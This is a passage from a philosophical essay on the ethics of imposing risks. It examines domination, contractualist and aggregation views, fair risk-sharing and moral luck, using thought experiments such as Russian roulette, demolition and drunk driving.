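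One of Maheshwari and Nyholm's examples is a cleaner at Citigroup who said in March 2020 that she would not have gone to her shift had she known she might be exposed to the coronavirus. They think her employers wronged her even though she didn't catch it, because the employers could decide how much danger she faced without asking or telling her, and she could not easily leave. On their view, domination does not require a standing relationship or an imbalance of power. For example, when two drunk drivers endanger each other, each gains power over the other's life.

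The domination account makes the extra wrong depend less on probability than the other isolationist accounts do. Maheshwari and Nyholm allow that domination comes in degrees, but the degree depends on how many of a person's options are at someone else's mercy, how important those options are, and how well rules and institutions protect her. A more dangerous virus might threaten more important options. But halving the infection rate does not halve an employer's power over staff he can send into danger at will.

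This makes small risks hard to account for. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without their consent. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest that any domination here is only a pro tanto wrong, which the benefits of playing outweigh. But if the wrong doesn't shrink with the risk, it is unclear why a game of frisbee would outweigh it. They could reply that the thrower hardly dominates anyone, since domination is power that someone can use with impunity, and a thrower who injures a stranger will have to answer for it. But a drunk driver who injures someone will have to answer for it too, so the same reasoning would imply that drunk drivers hardly dominate anyone.

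The account is also incomplete. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that it does not naturally cover risks to babies or to a sleeping dog, and they suggest that different risks may be wrong for different reasons.

### The wrong of what might have happened

Maheshwari's own, much simpler unificationist proposal is that risking a killing is wrong because killing is wrong. Most people would say the same if asked what was wrong with Russian roulette, and the proposal covers the cases of babies, dogs and blanks.

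Judith Jarvis Thomson raised the difficulty that the player didn't kill or harm anyone, so it is hard to see how the wrong of a killing could explain the wrong of the risk. Maheshwari answers that the explanation needs only the general fact that killing is wrong, which is true whether or not the gun goes off. She compares risking to trying. Even when an attempt to kill someone fails, we can explain why it was wrong by saying that killing is wrong.

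Tom Parr and Adam Slavny had already proposed a similar account, on which risking an act is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that would make the act wrong. This is very close to the proportional view. If killing someone is wrong because it takes away her future, pulling the trigger is wrong because it might do so, and it is natural to discount that reason by the probability that she will lose her future.

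But Maheshwari points out that some of the facts that make an act wrong may be present already. Suppose that a killing is wrong partly because the killer intends it. Someone who plays roulette hoping to kill the sleeper does not make it more probable that he will intend her death, because he intends it now. If 100 of the 600 units of wrong in a killing come from the intention and 500 from the death, one pull of the trigger with that intention should count as

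500/6 + 100 ≈ 183

and not as 100. So even an account that starts from the wrong of killing can imply that part of that wrong is fully present in the risk.

Maheshwari's account gives no such formula. She observes that the more wrong an act is, the more wrong it is to risk it, which explains why a risk of death is worse than an equal risk of a bruise. But killing is equally wrong whether the chance of it is one in six or one in a billion, so its wrongness can't explain why the first risk is worse. Maheshwari does not regard isolationism as a rival and thinks a complete theory might include both kinds of wrong.

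### Whether likelier killings are worse

All these accounts are about risks that do not materialize. Lazar thinks the size of a risk still matters after somebody has died. In two versions of his example, a demolition worker named Allie destroys a building and kills Bruce, who was inside. In the first, the building has passed a check and she hears nothing, so she puts the probability that anyone is inside at 0.01. In the second, she hears a voice that might be a television and puts the probability at 0.8. A common view is that she does the same wrong to Bruce in both cases and is only more to blame in the second.

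Lazar's first argument is about disrespect. He infers how much Allie values not killing someone from the odds she accepted. That value is at most her profit divided by the probability of killing, which is 100 times her profit at a probability of 0.01 and 1.25 times at 0.8. Even if she regrets Bruce's death, or believes that she is sending him to heaven, Lazar thinks her choice still shows how little weight she gave him.

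He says that her disrespect is roughly proportional to the probability, but that depends on how we measure disrespect. Suppose that the profit is $10,000 and that she ought to value a life at $10.6 million, the figure used earlier for a statistical life. If she takes the profit when the probability is 0.01, she values Bruce's life at no more than $1 million. If she takes it at 0.8, she values his life at no more than $12,500. She therefore undervalues it by a factor of at least 10.6 in the first case and 848 in the second, an 80-fold increase that matches the increase in risk. But if we measure the disrespect by the shortfall in dollars, it is at least $9.6 million in the first case and just under $10.6 million in the second, only about a tenth more.

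By this argument, the extra wrong depends on Allie's profit as well as the probability of harm. If she stood to make $800,000 in the second case, the limit would again be $1 million, and she would show Bruce no more disrespect at a probability of 0.8 than she did at 0.01 for $10,000.

The same inference gives an odd result for drunk driving. A man who drives home drunk to save a $40 taxi fare, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, shows only that he values a stranger's life at no more than $40 million, so he may still value it at several times the official figure. If the chance is one in 27,000, the limit falls to about $1.1 million, and he does seem to value other people's lives too little. Lazar's argument therefore does not show that a single drunk trip is disrespectful if the lower estimate of the risk is correct.

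Lazar's second argument is about security. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that some goods depend on what would happen in other circumstances. Two people are not really friends if one would drop the other for losing his money. Similarly, Lazar thinks we are secure only if our escape from wrongful harm does not depend on luck. If Allie goes ahead at 0.8, she shows that she would also go ahead at any lower probability, whereas going ahead at 0.01 shows much less. So she leaves Bruce's safety more to luck in the first case, and this is an additional harm to him even though he dies in both.

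This extra harm grows with p, but there is no reason to expect it to grow in proportion. It depends on how many situations Allie would be willing to proceed in. Most buildings awaiting demolition are almost certainly empty, so if she would accept a 1 per cent risk, she might already be willing to proceed with nearly all of them. Bowen also doubts that other people's attitudes affect how well someone's life goes, unless she has a valuable relationship with them. He would rather say that people have a right not to be put by others in a position where they could easily have come to harm.

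It is unclear whose risk counts when the victim could be any of several people. Suppose Allie is 80 per cent sure that exactly one of ten people is in the building, and each is equally likely to be there. Her probability of killing Bruce is then only 0.08. Lazar calls the question tricky, but he thinks she wrongs Bruce just as gravely as if only Bruce could have been there. He suggests treating Bruce's complaint as one Bruce makes on behalf of everyone who might have been in his place.

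### The objection from blame

Critics may say that Lazar has judged Allie's character rather than her act. He answers that the security argument is about a harm to Bruce, so it cannot be only about her character. He also thinks that how much she is to blame can differ from how wrong her act was, as when someone has secretly drugged her. And if she would have gone ahead at a probability of 0.8 but in fact faced one of 0.01, her willingness to act at the higher probability counts against her but doesn't make her act worse. He compares her to a racist who assaults someone only because he is drunk and wants a fight. The victim may be dismayed to learn of the man's racism, but it played no part in the assault.

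His other reply is that disrespect gives people a reason to act differently. If Allie knows that one of two acts would show Bruce more disrespect, she has a reason to choose the other. He thinks that anyone who accepts this but calls the difference one of blame is disagreeing only about words.

This reply is weaker than it looks. If Allie can demolish either of two buildings, one with a 0.8 chance of being occupied and one with a 0.01 chance, she has an excellent reason to choose the second, because she will probably not kill anybody. The critic can accept that reason without thinking that disrespect adds to it.

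The cases in which the victim dies are also less clear than Lazar suggests. He imagines that Allie kills Bruce with a 1,000-chamber revolver, and finds it obvious that she wrongs him more if 999 chambers were loaded than if only one was. He explains away the contrary intuition by saying that the intention to kill an innocent person for no reason is so bad that it keeps us from noticing anything else. That may be true, but Bruce loses just as much either way, and we can explain the difference equally well by saying that Allie merely deserves more blame for loading 999 chambers.

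### More than a fraction of a killing

If exposing someone to a risk is a wrong of its own, the player who kills the sleeper has done that wrong too. If H is the wrong of the death itself and R(p) is the wrong of exposing her to a risk p, the killing is a wrong of H + R(p). The expected wrong of the gamble is, as before, pH + R(p), because pulling the trigger is certain to expose her to the risk but kills her only with probability p. A fraction p of the wrong of the killing would be only pH + pR(p). The gamble is therefore worse than that fraction by (1 − p)R(p), which is more than zero whenever the extra wrong exists and death is not certain.

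This alone does not refute the proportional view, because that view compares the risk with a certain killing. The wrong of a certain killing is H + R(1), and if R(p) is proportional to p, the expected wrong of the risk is exactly p times that. In the table, H is 500 and the extra wrong reaches 100 when death is certain, except in the first row. The figures are for one pull of the trigger with one bullet in six chambers.

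| Extra wrong of exposure | Expected wrong of one pull | A sixth of the killing it might become | A sixth of a certain killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Grows faster than the risk (100p²) | 86 | 84 | 100 |
| Proportional to the risk (100p) | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| The same at any risk (100) | 183 | 100 | 100 |

The proportional view can still be true if Lazar is right that disrespect is proportional to probability, but not if the extra wrong of exposing someone to a risk is the same at every probability. If that extra wrong grows faster than the probability, the proportional view overstates how wrong small risks are.

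Finkelstein's idea of absorption does not help. If the extra wrong disappears when the sleeper dies, every killing is a wrong of H alone, however likely it was. The expected wrong of a risk is then pH + (1 − p)R(p). This is still more than p times the wrong of a killing, and now it is more even when R(p) is proportional to p.

Allie's case differs from roulette, where the sleeper is present and can be endangered whether or not the gun fires. Lazar thinks that Allie wrongs no one if nobody had any prospect of being in the building. The extra wrong then arises only if she kills somebody, so the expected wrong is p(H + R(p)), which is exactly p times the wrong of the killing that might result. This is less than p times the wrong of a certain killing because, on Lazar's view, a killing is less wrong if it was less likely.

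For a ten-mile drunk trip with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, an extra wrong of 100p adds one ten-thousandth of a unit. An extra wrong could make the trip gravely wrong only if it hardly shrank with the risk. A wrongful intention would meet that condition, but the driver doesn't intend to hurt anyone. Domination might also meet it. Maheshwari and Nyholm think that a reckless driver takes other people's lives into his hands, while careful drivers keep to rules that protect everyone. But a sober driver who goes slightly over the speed limit breaks those rules too, and few people would call that a grave wrong.

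## Small risks to many people

A risk that hardly wrongs anyone who bears it may still kill somebody if enough people bear it. These three acts each have an expected death toll of one: killing one person for certain, exposing a thousand people to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death each, and exposing a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each. If killing is 600 units of wrong, then on the proportional view the wrong to each person is 600, 0.6 and 0.0006 units respectively, and the total is 600 for every act.

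The acts differ in how many people they might kill. The first is certain to kill exactly one. If the million risks are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 26 per cent chance that two or more people do. The thousand larger risks give almost the same figures, since (999/1,000)^1,000 is also about 0.37.

Suppose instead that the million people hold numbered tickets, and a machine draws one number and kills whoever holds it. Each person's risk is still one in a million, but exactly one of them will die. Or suppose that a gas has a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all and will otherwise harm nobody. As with the chemical in the river, how the risks are linked makes no difference on the proportional view. But ranking the acts as equally wrong requires adding up the wrongs done to different people, the step that made the argument from shares controversial.

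Most people don't treat the three acts as equal. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, quotes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, strangers will mail in many small donations. If hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, causing a few more preventable deaths, hardly anyone will give money. The girl is an identified victim, and the patients who will die are statistical victims.

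### Justifying an act to each person

One defence of treating the three acts differently comes from contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed. Contractualists hold that an act is permissible only if we could justify it to each person, by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare people's complaints one at a time and don't add them up. Steuwer (2021) discusses one of Scanlon's examples in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. Jones is suffering agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue Jones, however many viewers would be upset.

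A contractualist can agree with the proportional view that a one-in-a-million risk of death gives someone a millionth of the complaint that certain death would. But he can't add a million of these complaints together to match the complaint of one person who is sure to die.

Ex ante contractualists judge an act by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, examines the version that the philosopher Johann Frick developed. In Frick's main case, a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

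- The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- The second gives each child an independent 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.
- The third saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom we can already name.

Frick begins with a single child, whom Rüger calls Ann. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine then has an expected value of 8 for her, and the second has 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. So Frick would choose the second vaccine, although about a thousand children will die. We could tell each family that we did what was best for their child on the evidence we had.

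Frick ranks the third vaccine last because each of the thousand named children has an undiscounted complaint. On the proportional view, it is no worse than the second, since both have a thousand expected deaths.

Ex post contractualists look at what each person will end up with. Otsuka (2015), in *Risking Life and Limb*, argues that we should discount a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, not by the chance that a particular person will. In one of his cases, a government can avert a disaster only by releasing a hazard over Florida, where Bob Johnson will lose a leg, or over California, where exactly one of forty million people will die. The California victim might be determined by a genetic predisposition or picked by a giant roulette wheel in the sky. In both versions, Otsuka thinks the government should choose Florida, because someone in California would otherwise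 die and our inability to identify that person doesn't reduce the loss.

Steuwer suggests that when it is uncertain whether anyone will die, ex post contractualists should consider whoever turns out worst off and discount that person's complaint by the chance that he is unharmed. The table applies this to the earlier cases.

| Act | Chance that nobody dies | Total wrong on the proportional view | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post |
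|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing one person | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| A thousand independent risks of one in a thousand | 37% | 600 | 0.6 | 379 |
| A million independent risks of one in a million | 37% | 600 | 0.0006 | 379 |
| A draw that kills exactly one of a million | 0 | 600 | 0.0006 | 600 |
| A gas that kills all of a million people or nobody | 99.9999% | 600 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

Otsuka would reject part of the last column. He thinks we should prevent the greatest expected harm even when we don't know who the victims would be or how many, which would make all five acts equally hard to justify. Steuwer invented a version of the gas case to show the difficulty for ex post contractualists. Whoever turns out worst off in that case had only a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so an ex post contractualist can reach 600 only by adding up a million tiny complaints. The contractualist must then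 explain why we may not also add up the complaints of the football viewers.

Those who agree with Otsuka could reply that even a tiny chance of death gives someone a different kind of complaint from missing part of a match. But as Steuwer points out, ex ante contractualists could then add up tiny chances of death too, and there would be much less reason to prefer the ex post view.

Suikkanen combines the two approaches, counting both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they live under. This seems sensible, but anyone who combines them still has to decide how much each should count when they conflict.

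### Hostages behind opaque glass

Rüger objects that on Frick's view, hiding a victim's identity can make it permissible to kill him. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot at the last box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter and leave the hostages slightly disfigured. You must choose which he does. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, every contractualist will tell you to spare her, because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's.

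Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in which. Rüger assigns a healthy life a value of 10 and a disfigured one 9.5. If the villain shoots at the last box, each hostage's expected value is 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is only 9.52. On Frick's view, you should therefore let him kill whoever is in the last box.

The verdict depends on the number of hostages. Sparing the last box improves each hostage's prospects if there are fewer than 21 and worsens them if there are more. At exactly 21, it makes no difference to their prospects, because twenty disfigurements of half a unit add up to the 10 units the victim would lose. So Frick's view gives the same answer here as adding up everyone's losses, the method contractualists set out to avoid.

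This is part of a wider worry, which James (2012) presents as one side of a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. If contractualists consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice would differ from that of cost-benefit analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from little more than expected utility theory, impartiality and the principle that we should choose whatever is better for each person's prospects.

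Steuwer replies for the ex ante side that contractualists should use objective chances instead of the probabilities that reflect our ignorance. Somebody is already in the last box, and if the villain shoots, that person is certain to die, whether or not we know his name. He is doomed, so he has a full complaint. When a truly random wheel determines the victim, nobody is doomed beforehand. Whoever dies is luckless, and we can tell him that he had an excellent chance of surviving. Steuwer would therefore spare the hostage in the last box but let a Californian chosen by the wheel die to save Bob's leg.

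This deals with the hostages, but it doesn't help with a case of Dougherty's. A billion people have swallowed poison, and a random wheel will hand out the antidote, one vial per person, until it runs out. You can make a billion vials that save lives but do nothing for headaches, or a billion minus one that also cure headaches. If a cured headache is worth a one-in-a-billion risk of death, the second option gives everyone better prospects. But it seems wrong to make one vial too few, knowing that someone will die, even though the wheel picks that person at random.

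On Steuwer's distinction between doomed and luckless victims, whether a vaccine is justified also depends on how it kills. If a vaccine kills one person in a million, that person was doomed if the cause was a rare gene but luckless if it was a random mutation, and the vaccine is easier to justify in the second case. Steuwer accepts this. But Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level. If they don't, every victim is doomed, and the distinction can't be used to justify any actual vaccine.

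A story about an Allied air base in the Second World War gives Steuwer's view some support, though Anatol Rapoport, who told it, couldn't vouch for its truth. Only one pilot in four survived his missions. Half of the pilots could have done the whole job by carrying more bombs and less fuel, but they would have had no way to return. Under this plan, 50 of every 100 pilots would have died instead of about 75, yet the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the base was right not to send anyone to certain death.

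On the proportional view, the rejected plan was better because it would have saved 25 lives in every hundred. It would also have doubled each pilot's chance of surviving, as judged before the lots were drawn. Understandably, nobody wanted to order men onto a flight with no return, but it is less clear that this reluctance should outweigh 25 deaths.

Identified victims raise a further problem for Frick. In one example, Jones is trapped in a mine, and the money for his rescue could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of a hundred other miners. Improving the mine would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones's complaint against certain death is fifty times as strong as any other miner's complaint against an extra 2 percentage points of risk. With a thousand other miners, improving the mine would save twenty lives on average.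 Frick's theory would still favour rescuing Jones, but he admits that this goes too far and would let other moral principles overrule the theory.

Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could do the same whenever their own theory gives a bad answer. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about the conflict between saving the most people and saving those most at risk. He thinks the ex ante approach captures many of our intuitions but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

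### One decision for a state or many for its counties

On the ex post view, it can be wrong to impose a risk that everyone has good reason to accept. In Frick's vaccine case, an ex post contractualist would have to paralyse one leg of each of a million children to prevent about a thousand deaths. Steuwer gives another example, in which the verdict depends on who makes the decision. A pollutant will make each of forty million Californians lose a little finger. A chemical would neutralise it, but has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of killing each person.

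If the state government decides whether to release the chemical, there is a 63 per cent chance that a release will kill someone. If killing counts as 600 units, the worst-off person's complaint is 379. In a county of 450,000 people, the chance is about 1.1 per cent and the complaint is about 7. If losing a finger counts as 10, the state may not release the chemical, but every county of that size may. Yet each Californian faces the same choice between a finger and a tiny risk, whoever makes the decision.

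Otsuka might avoid this by comparing expected totals, but only if he adds up the fingers as well as the deaths. If he adds up only the deaths, the expected harm is still 600 for the state and 7 for the county, so the same problem arises. If he includes the fingers, the chemical is clearly justified at both levels, since forty million fingers come to 400 million units. But contractualists reject this sort of sum when they rescue Jones from the transmitter room.

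Another reply is that people accept such risks only because they don't know what will happen to them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against always choosing what gives each person the best prospects. Some choices improve everyone's prospects a little but leave the people who end up worst off much worse off, which they illustrate with a decision about mammograms that a US health panel faced in 2009. Suppose a vaccine is certain to kill everyone with a particular gene. A guardian who knew her child had the gene would refuse the vaccine. We know that there is such a child, so it seems wrong to rely on consent that depends on the guardian's ignorance.

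This is a good reply when the victim's fate is already settled. It doesn't help with the pollutant, because Steuwer stipulates that the risks are truly random, so even a perfectly informed guardian would have nothing more to learn.

A defender of the ex post view could also separate the decision from the act. Perhaps each county is right to decide to release the chemical, but the act still wrongs anyone it kills. The level of government then doesn't affect whether the act wrongs that person. But on this view the wrong depends entirely on luck, so two counties that took the same risk would have done very different wrongs if only one release killed someone.

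Ex post contractualists also do not agree that equal expected deaths are equally hard to justify. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) imagines that you must either fire a revolver with one loaded chamber in six at someone, or destroy a box with a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and is owed a justification, while the box may contain no one to whom a justification is owed.

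However, the same reasoning seems to favour destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a hundred people, which would mean about 17 expected deaths instead of one-sixth of a death. Zameska replies that the equal-treatment principle doesn't cover unequal losses, and that contractualists have trouble with large numbers anyway. This is true, but people who don't already accept contractualism will probably see it as a reason to reject the theory.

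### From tiny risks to a billion headaches

Contractualists want to say that no number of cured headaches is worth a life. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued against this in 1998. As Dougherty sets out the argument, it has two premises:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that each has a moderate headache for a day.
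3. So it is better that one person dies than that five million people have headaches.

Norcross supports the first premise by pointing out that five million such risks together have a more than 99 per cent chance of killing at least one person. He supports the second by arguing that it seems fine for someone with a headache to drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller, although she might die in a crash on the way. If it is better for one person to do this, it is presumably better for five million people to do it separately.

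Many deontologists don't think in terms of better and worse outcomes, so Dougherty rebuilt the argument around what we may do. His everyday example is driving a friend to the airport to save her the trouble of taking the subway, which exposes her to a slightly higher risk of death. To make the numbers precise, he imagines someone who has swallowed poison and will have a headache and then die. One antidote is certain to save her but won't cure the headache. The other will do both, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that it does nothing. The argument is roughly as follows:

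1. You may give one person the riskier antidote.
2. If you may give it once, you may give it to each person in any sequence of similar cases.
3. If the sequence is long enough, it is nearly certain that about one person in every billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches.
4. If it is wrong to bring about a result, it is wrong to make that result nearly certain.
5. So you may cure 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving one life.

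With only a billion people, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies. With twenty billion, the chance falls to about two in a billion.

Ex ante contractualists would reject the fourth premise. They think it can be wrong to abandon someone who is sure to die, but permissible to perform many acts that will almost certainly lead to the same result, if each act was in the interest of the person it affected. Dougherty answers them with the case of the missing vial. They would also reject Norcross's first premise, since nobody among the five million has more than a trivial complaint.

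Ex post contractualists would reject the second premise of both Dougherty's and Norcross's arguments. They can say that a few risks are permissible but a billion are not, because somebody will then die to relieve other people's headaches. Parfit's view that we shouldn't ignore a tiny chance when we will take it very many times also suggests this answer.

Dougherty thinks it is a mistake. Suppose you leave home and wonder whether you left the gas on. If the small convenience of not going back is worth the risk today, it doesn't stop being worth it because you took the same risk last Tuesday. So if a thousand such conveniences aren't worth a thousand such risks, then one isn't worth one. This seems right when the risks are independent. Someone could appeal to Tenenbaum's idea that a series of acts may be wrong even though each act in it is permissible. But it would be strange to refuse the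 billionth patient an antidote that is in her interest because of what the others received.

One could also reject the first premise and hold that we should never expose anyone to a risk of death for a small benefit. Dougherty notes that this would rule out lifts to the airport, sushi and kisses. He doesn't say which claim we should give up. Norcross accepts the conclusion that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

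In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar aims to keep the judgement about headaches without ruling out ordinary driving. He would add up only interests serious enough to compete with the interest on the other side. He tests this by asking whether someone would have to bear the smaller loss to spare a stranger the larger one. You would have to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so no number of headaches counts against a life. Losing your legs is more than you would have to bear, so if enough people would lose theirs, that might outweigh one death.

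It is hard to decide when a risk of death becomes small enough for headaches to count against it. Lazar thinks we must save people from headaches rather than spare one person a sufficiently small chance of death. The proportional view makes this hard to combine with his judgement about certain death. If curing one headache justifies a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone, the cure must be worth at least 0.0000006 units. A billion cures are then worth at least 600, unless their value doesn't add up the way the risks do. Anyone who keeps multiplying risks by their probability must therefore deny either that the value of cures adds up or that one headache is worth even a billionth of a death.

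### Sharing risks fairly

In the driving cases of Norcross and Dougherty, the passenger or patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit, and Dougherty explicitly excludes pedestrians. But someone who drives to the shop for popcorn also endangers others, such as pedestrians, who gain nothing from the trip. He might still argue that they are better off in a society where people may drive.

Hansson would test a risk by asking whether it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed to it. By this test, the risk that drivers impose on pedestrians isn't acceptable merely because drivers gain more than pedestrians lose.

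Most people would probably accept the risks of ordinary driving in return for its benefits. If everyone drove sober for forty years, each person would on average have a 0.4 per cent chance of killing another person, on Levitt and Porter's figures, and about the same chance of being killed by somebody else's driving. In return, they could travel when and where they liked for those forty years.

People who never drive are a harder case. A blind woman who lives beside a main road benefits from deliveries, buses and ambulances, so she may still gain overall, but she bears more of the danger than the commuters who pass her house and gets less of the benefit. The system might benefit her without being equitable. Compensation could help. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that victims of risky social practices should receive reasonable compensation, and that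 ex ante contractualism can't explain why. A system like Hansson's could include compensation as one of its terms.

Drunk driving seems to fail the test easily. If everyone were allowed to drive home drunk, children and adults who don't drink would face more danger and gain nothing.

The result is less clear in a town where every adult drives drunk equally often. On the lower estimate, including injuries, a ten-mile drunk trip does $30 of expected harm to other people. For each trip he takes, a driver would therefore bear about $30 of risk from his neighbours and save a $40 taxi fare. If he is also about as likely to kill himself as somebody else, that adds roughly $11 of risk, and he is no better off. On the higher estimate, he bears $1,100 of risk from his neighbours to save $40, so he is far worse off. Whether people benefit when they all drive drunk therefore depends on the same expected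 harm that the proportional view uses.

The test also depends on what counts as one system. A society that allowed both sober and drunk driving might be better for nearly everyone than one with no cars. If we judge that system as a whole, drunk driving passes. To rule it out, we have to compare the roads as they are with the same roads without drunk drivers. But then we could also compare them with roads that have lower speed limits, or roads where nobody drives to buy popcorn. Hansson's test needs some limit on these comparisons, or it will forbid every trip that is expected to do more harm than good to the people it endangers.

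Even with such a limit, the test only sorts risks into acceptable and unacceptable. Driving home drunk and playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person are both unacceptable, since neither belongs to a system that benefits the people at risk. We still have to mention that the roulette player's victim was far more likely to die to explain why he does the more serious wrong.

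## Luck, blame and punishment

Two people can take the same risk and do very different amounts of harm. In *Rationality & Criminal Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alice and Yelena drive home drunk at opposite ends of town, and each speeds through a red light. Yelena gets through safely, but Alice hits and kills a young pedestrian. Suppose they were equally drunk and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone at the light. (This is far above the average for a whole drunk trip, but most drunk drivers don't ignore traffic lights.) If killing is 600 units of wrong, then on the proportional view each did 0.6 units of wrong by taking the risk. Yet Alice could spend years in prison, while Yelena would probably only lose her licence, if the police caught her.

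Moral luck occurs when we are right to judge someone for something that depends largely on factors beyond her control. Neither driver, for example, controlled whether anyone was crossing the road. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term, expected it to sound like an oxymoron, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004). Moral luck conflicts with the control principle, which says that we may judge people for something only to the extent that it was under their control.

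In *Moral Luck*, Nagel argues that we can't easily give up either side of this conflict. If you leave the bath running with a baby in it, you know as you run upstairs that you have done something awful if the baby has drowned, and have merely been careless if it hasn't. Because you know this before you see the result, Nagel thinks the judgment is not just an emotional reaction to it. But the control principle also seems correct, and applying it might leave us nothing to judge, because luck affects our characters, our circumstances and the causes of our choices as well as the results.

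### Whether Alice did a graver wrong

Perhaps Alice did a more serious wrong simply because she killed somebody. Lewis notes in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* that someone who shoots a victim invades two of his rights, the right not to be endangered and the right not to be harmed, while someone who shoots and misses invades only the first. Likewise, Alice would have invaded both rights and Yelena only the first.

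If the death accounts for all of the wrong, Alice did 600 units and Yelena did none. The proportional view's figure of 0.6 is an average and describes neither of them. If a thousand people ran red lights at the same risk, we would expect one to do 600 units of wrong and the other 999 to do none. A driver deciding whether to stop could still use the figure to forecast the wrong she might do, just as she could use a lottery ticket's expected value to forecast what it might pay.

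Nagel suggests that when we judge negligence and attempted crimes, culpability seems to correspond to the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This resembles the proportional view, but the formula uses the actual outcome. Taken literally, it makes Yelena blameless, since the seriousness of her outcome is zero.

It also counts the risk twice if a driver's fault is proportional to the risk p that she takes. Her culpability for a death and her chance of causing one are then both proportional to p, so her expected culpability is proportional to p², and doubling the risk quadruples it. However, Nagel is only describing how people judge, and he thinks those judgments look irrational under the control principle.

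### Equal culpability

Alexander and Ferzan (2009), in *Crime and Culpability*, hold that people deserve punishment according to their culpability, which depends on the risks they believe they are imposing and their reasons for imposing them. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse argue that resulting harm is immaterial to what someone deserves. As Walen explains in a review, their argument depends on the assumption that normal people control their choices whatever their circumstances, but do not have the same control over what happens once they have released a risk that they can no longer stop.

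Alice and Yelena are then equally culpable, provided that they believed they were taking the same risk and had equally bad reasons. Killing the pedestrian added nothing to Alice's culpability, so Yelena is not a thousandth as culpable as Alice. The proportional view applies to blame only when we compare a low risk with a high one. Suppose a driver heads straight for a pedestrian, believing that she will certainly kill him, for reasons no better than Alice's and Yelena's. If culpability is proportional to believed risk, Alice and Yelena are each a thousandth as culpable as that driver. She would be just as culpable if her car stalled before it reached him.

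The theory does not require culpability to be exactly proportional to the believed risk. Culpability could rise faster or slower than that risk and still not depend on the result.

The emphasis on belief makes it hard to explain what drunk drivers are culpable for. According to Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, Alexander and Ferzan think conscious awareness of a risk is always necessary for culpability. But the LessWrong post describes both women as dazed and unaware of their surroundings. If they never saw the light, then on this view they were not culpable for running it, and we would have to blame them instead for whatever risk they recognised when they got into their cars.

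Luck also affects how much risk people impose. Suppose Zoe was in the same bar and would have driven home just as drunk, but a friend happened to offer her a lift. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman thinks that people who would freely have done wrong but for luck are as much to blame as those who did. Zoe would then be as blameworthy as Alice, although she put nobody at risk. If Zimmerman is right, the control principle rules out both the harm and its probability as measures of blame.

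Alexander and Ferzan could reply that Zoe never chose to drive, and that we should blame people only for choices they make. This reply is much easier to believe than Zimmerman's view. But Zoe didn't control whether she would face the choice, so they need to explain why luck in opportunities can affect blame if luck in results can't.

People who think the two drivers are equally culpable must also explain why Alice seems worse. One explanation is that a death is evidence about how dangerous the driver was. Suppose half of the drunk drivers who run a light have a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone, and the other half, who are less drunk, have a 1-in-10,000 chance. A driver who kills somebody is then 91 per cent likely to come from the more dangerous half. This is a reason to think slightly worse of her, since drivers who kill would on average be only about 1.7 times as dangerous as the rest.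 If blood tests show that Alice and Yelena were equally drunk, we learn even less from the death.

Lewis makes a similar complaint about punishing successful criminals more because they probably tried harder. Even if older criminals tended to try harder than younger ones, and age were a better guide to effort than success is, setting sentences by age would still be unjust.

### Equal blame, unequal debts

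Someone can accept that the drivers are equally to blame and still think that Alice owes more. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel and which may include wanting to make amends. Susan Wolf thinks it is a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of our actions beyond what justice requires. On this view, Alice should apologise to the pedestrian's family and do what she can for them, while Yelena has nobody to apologise to.

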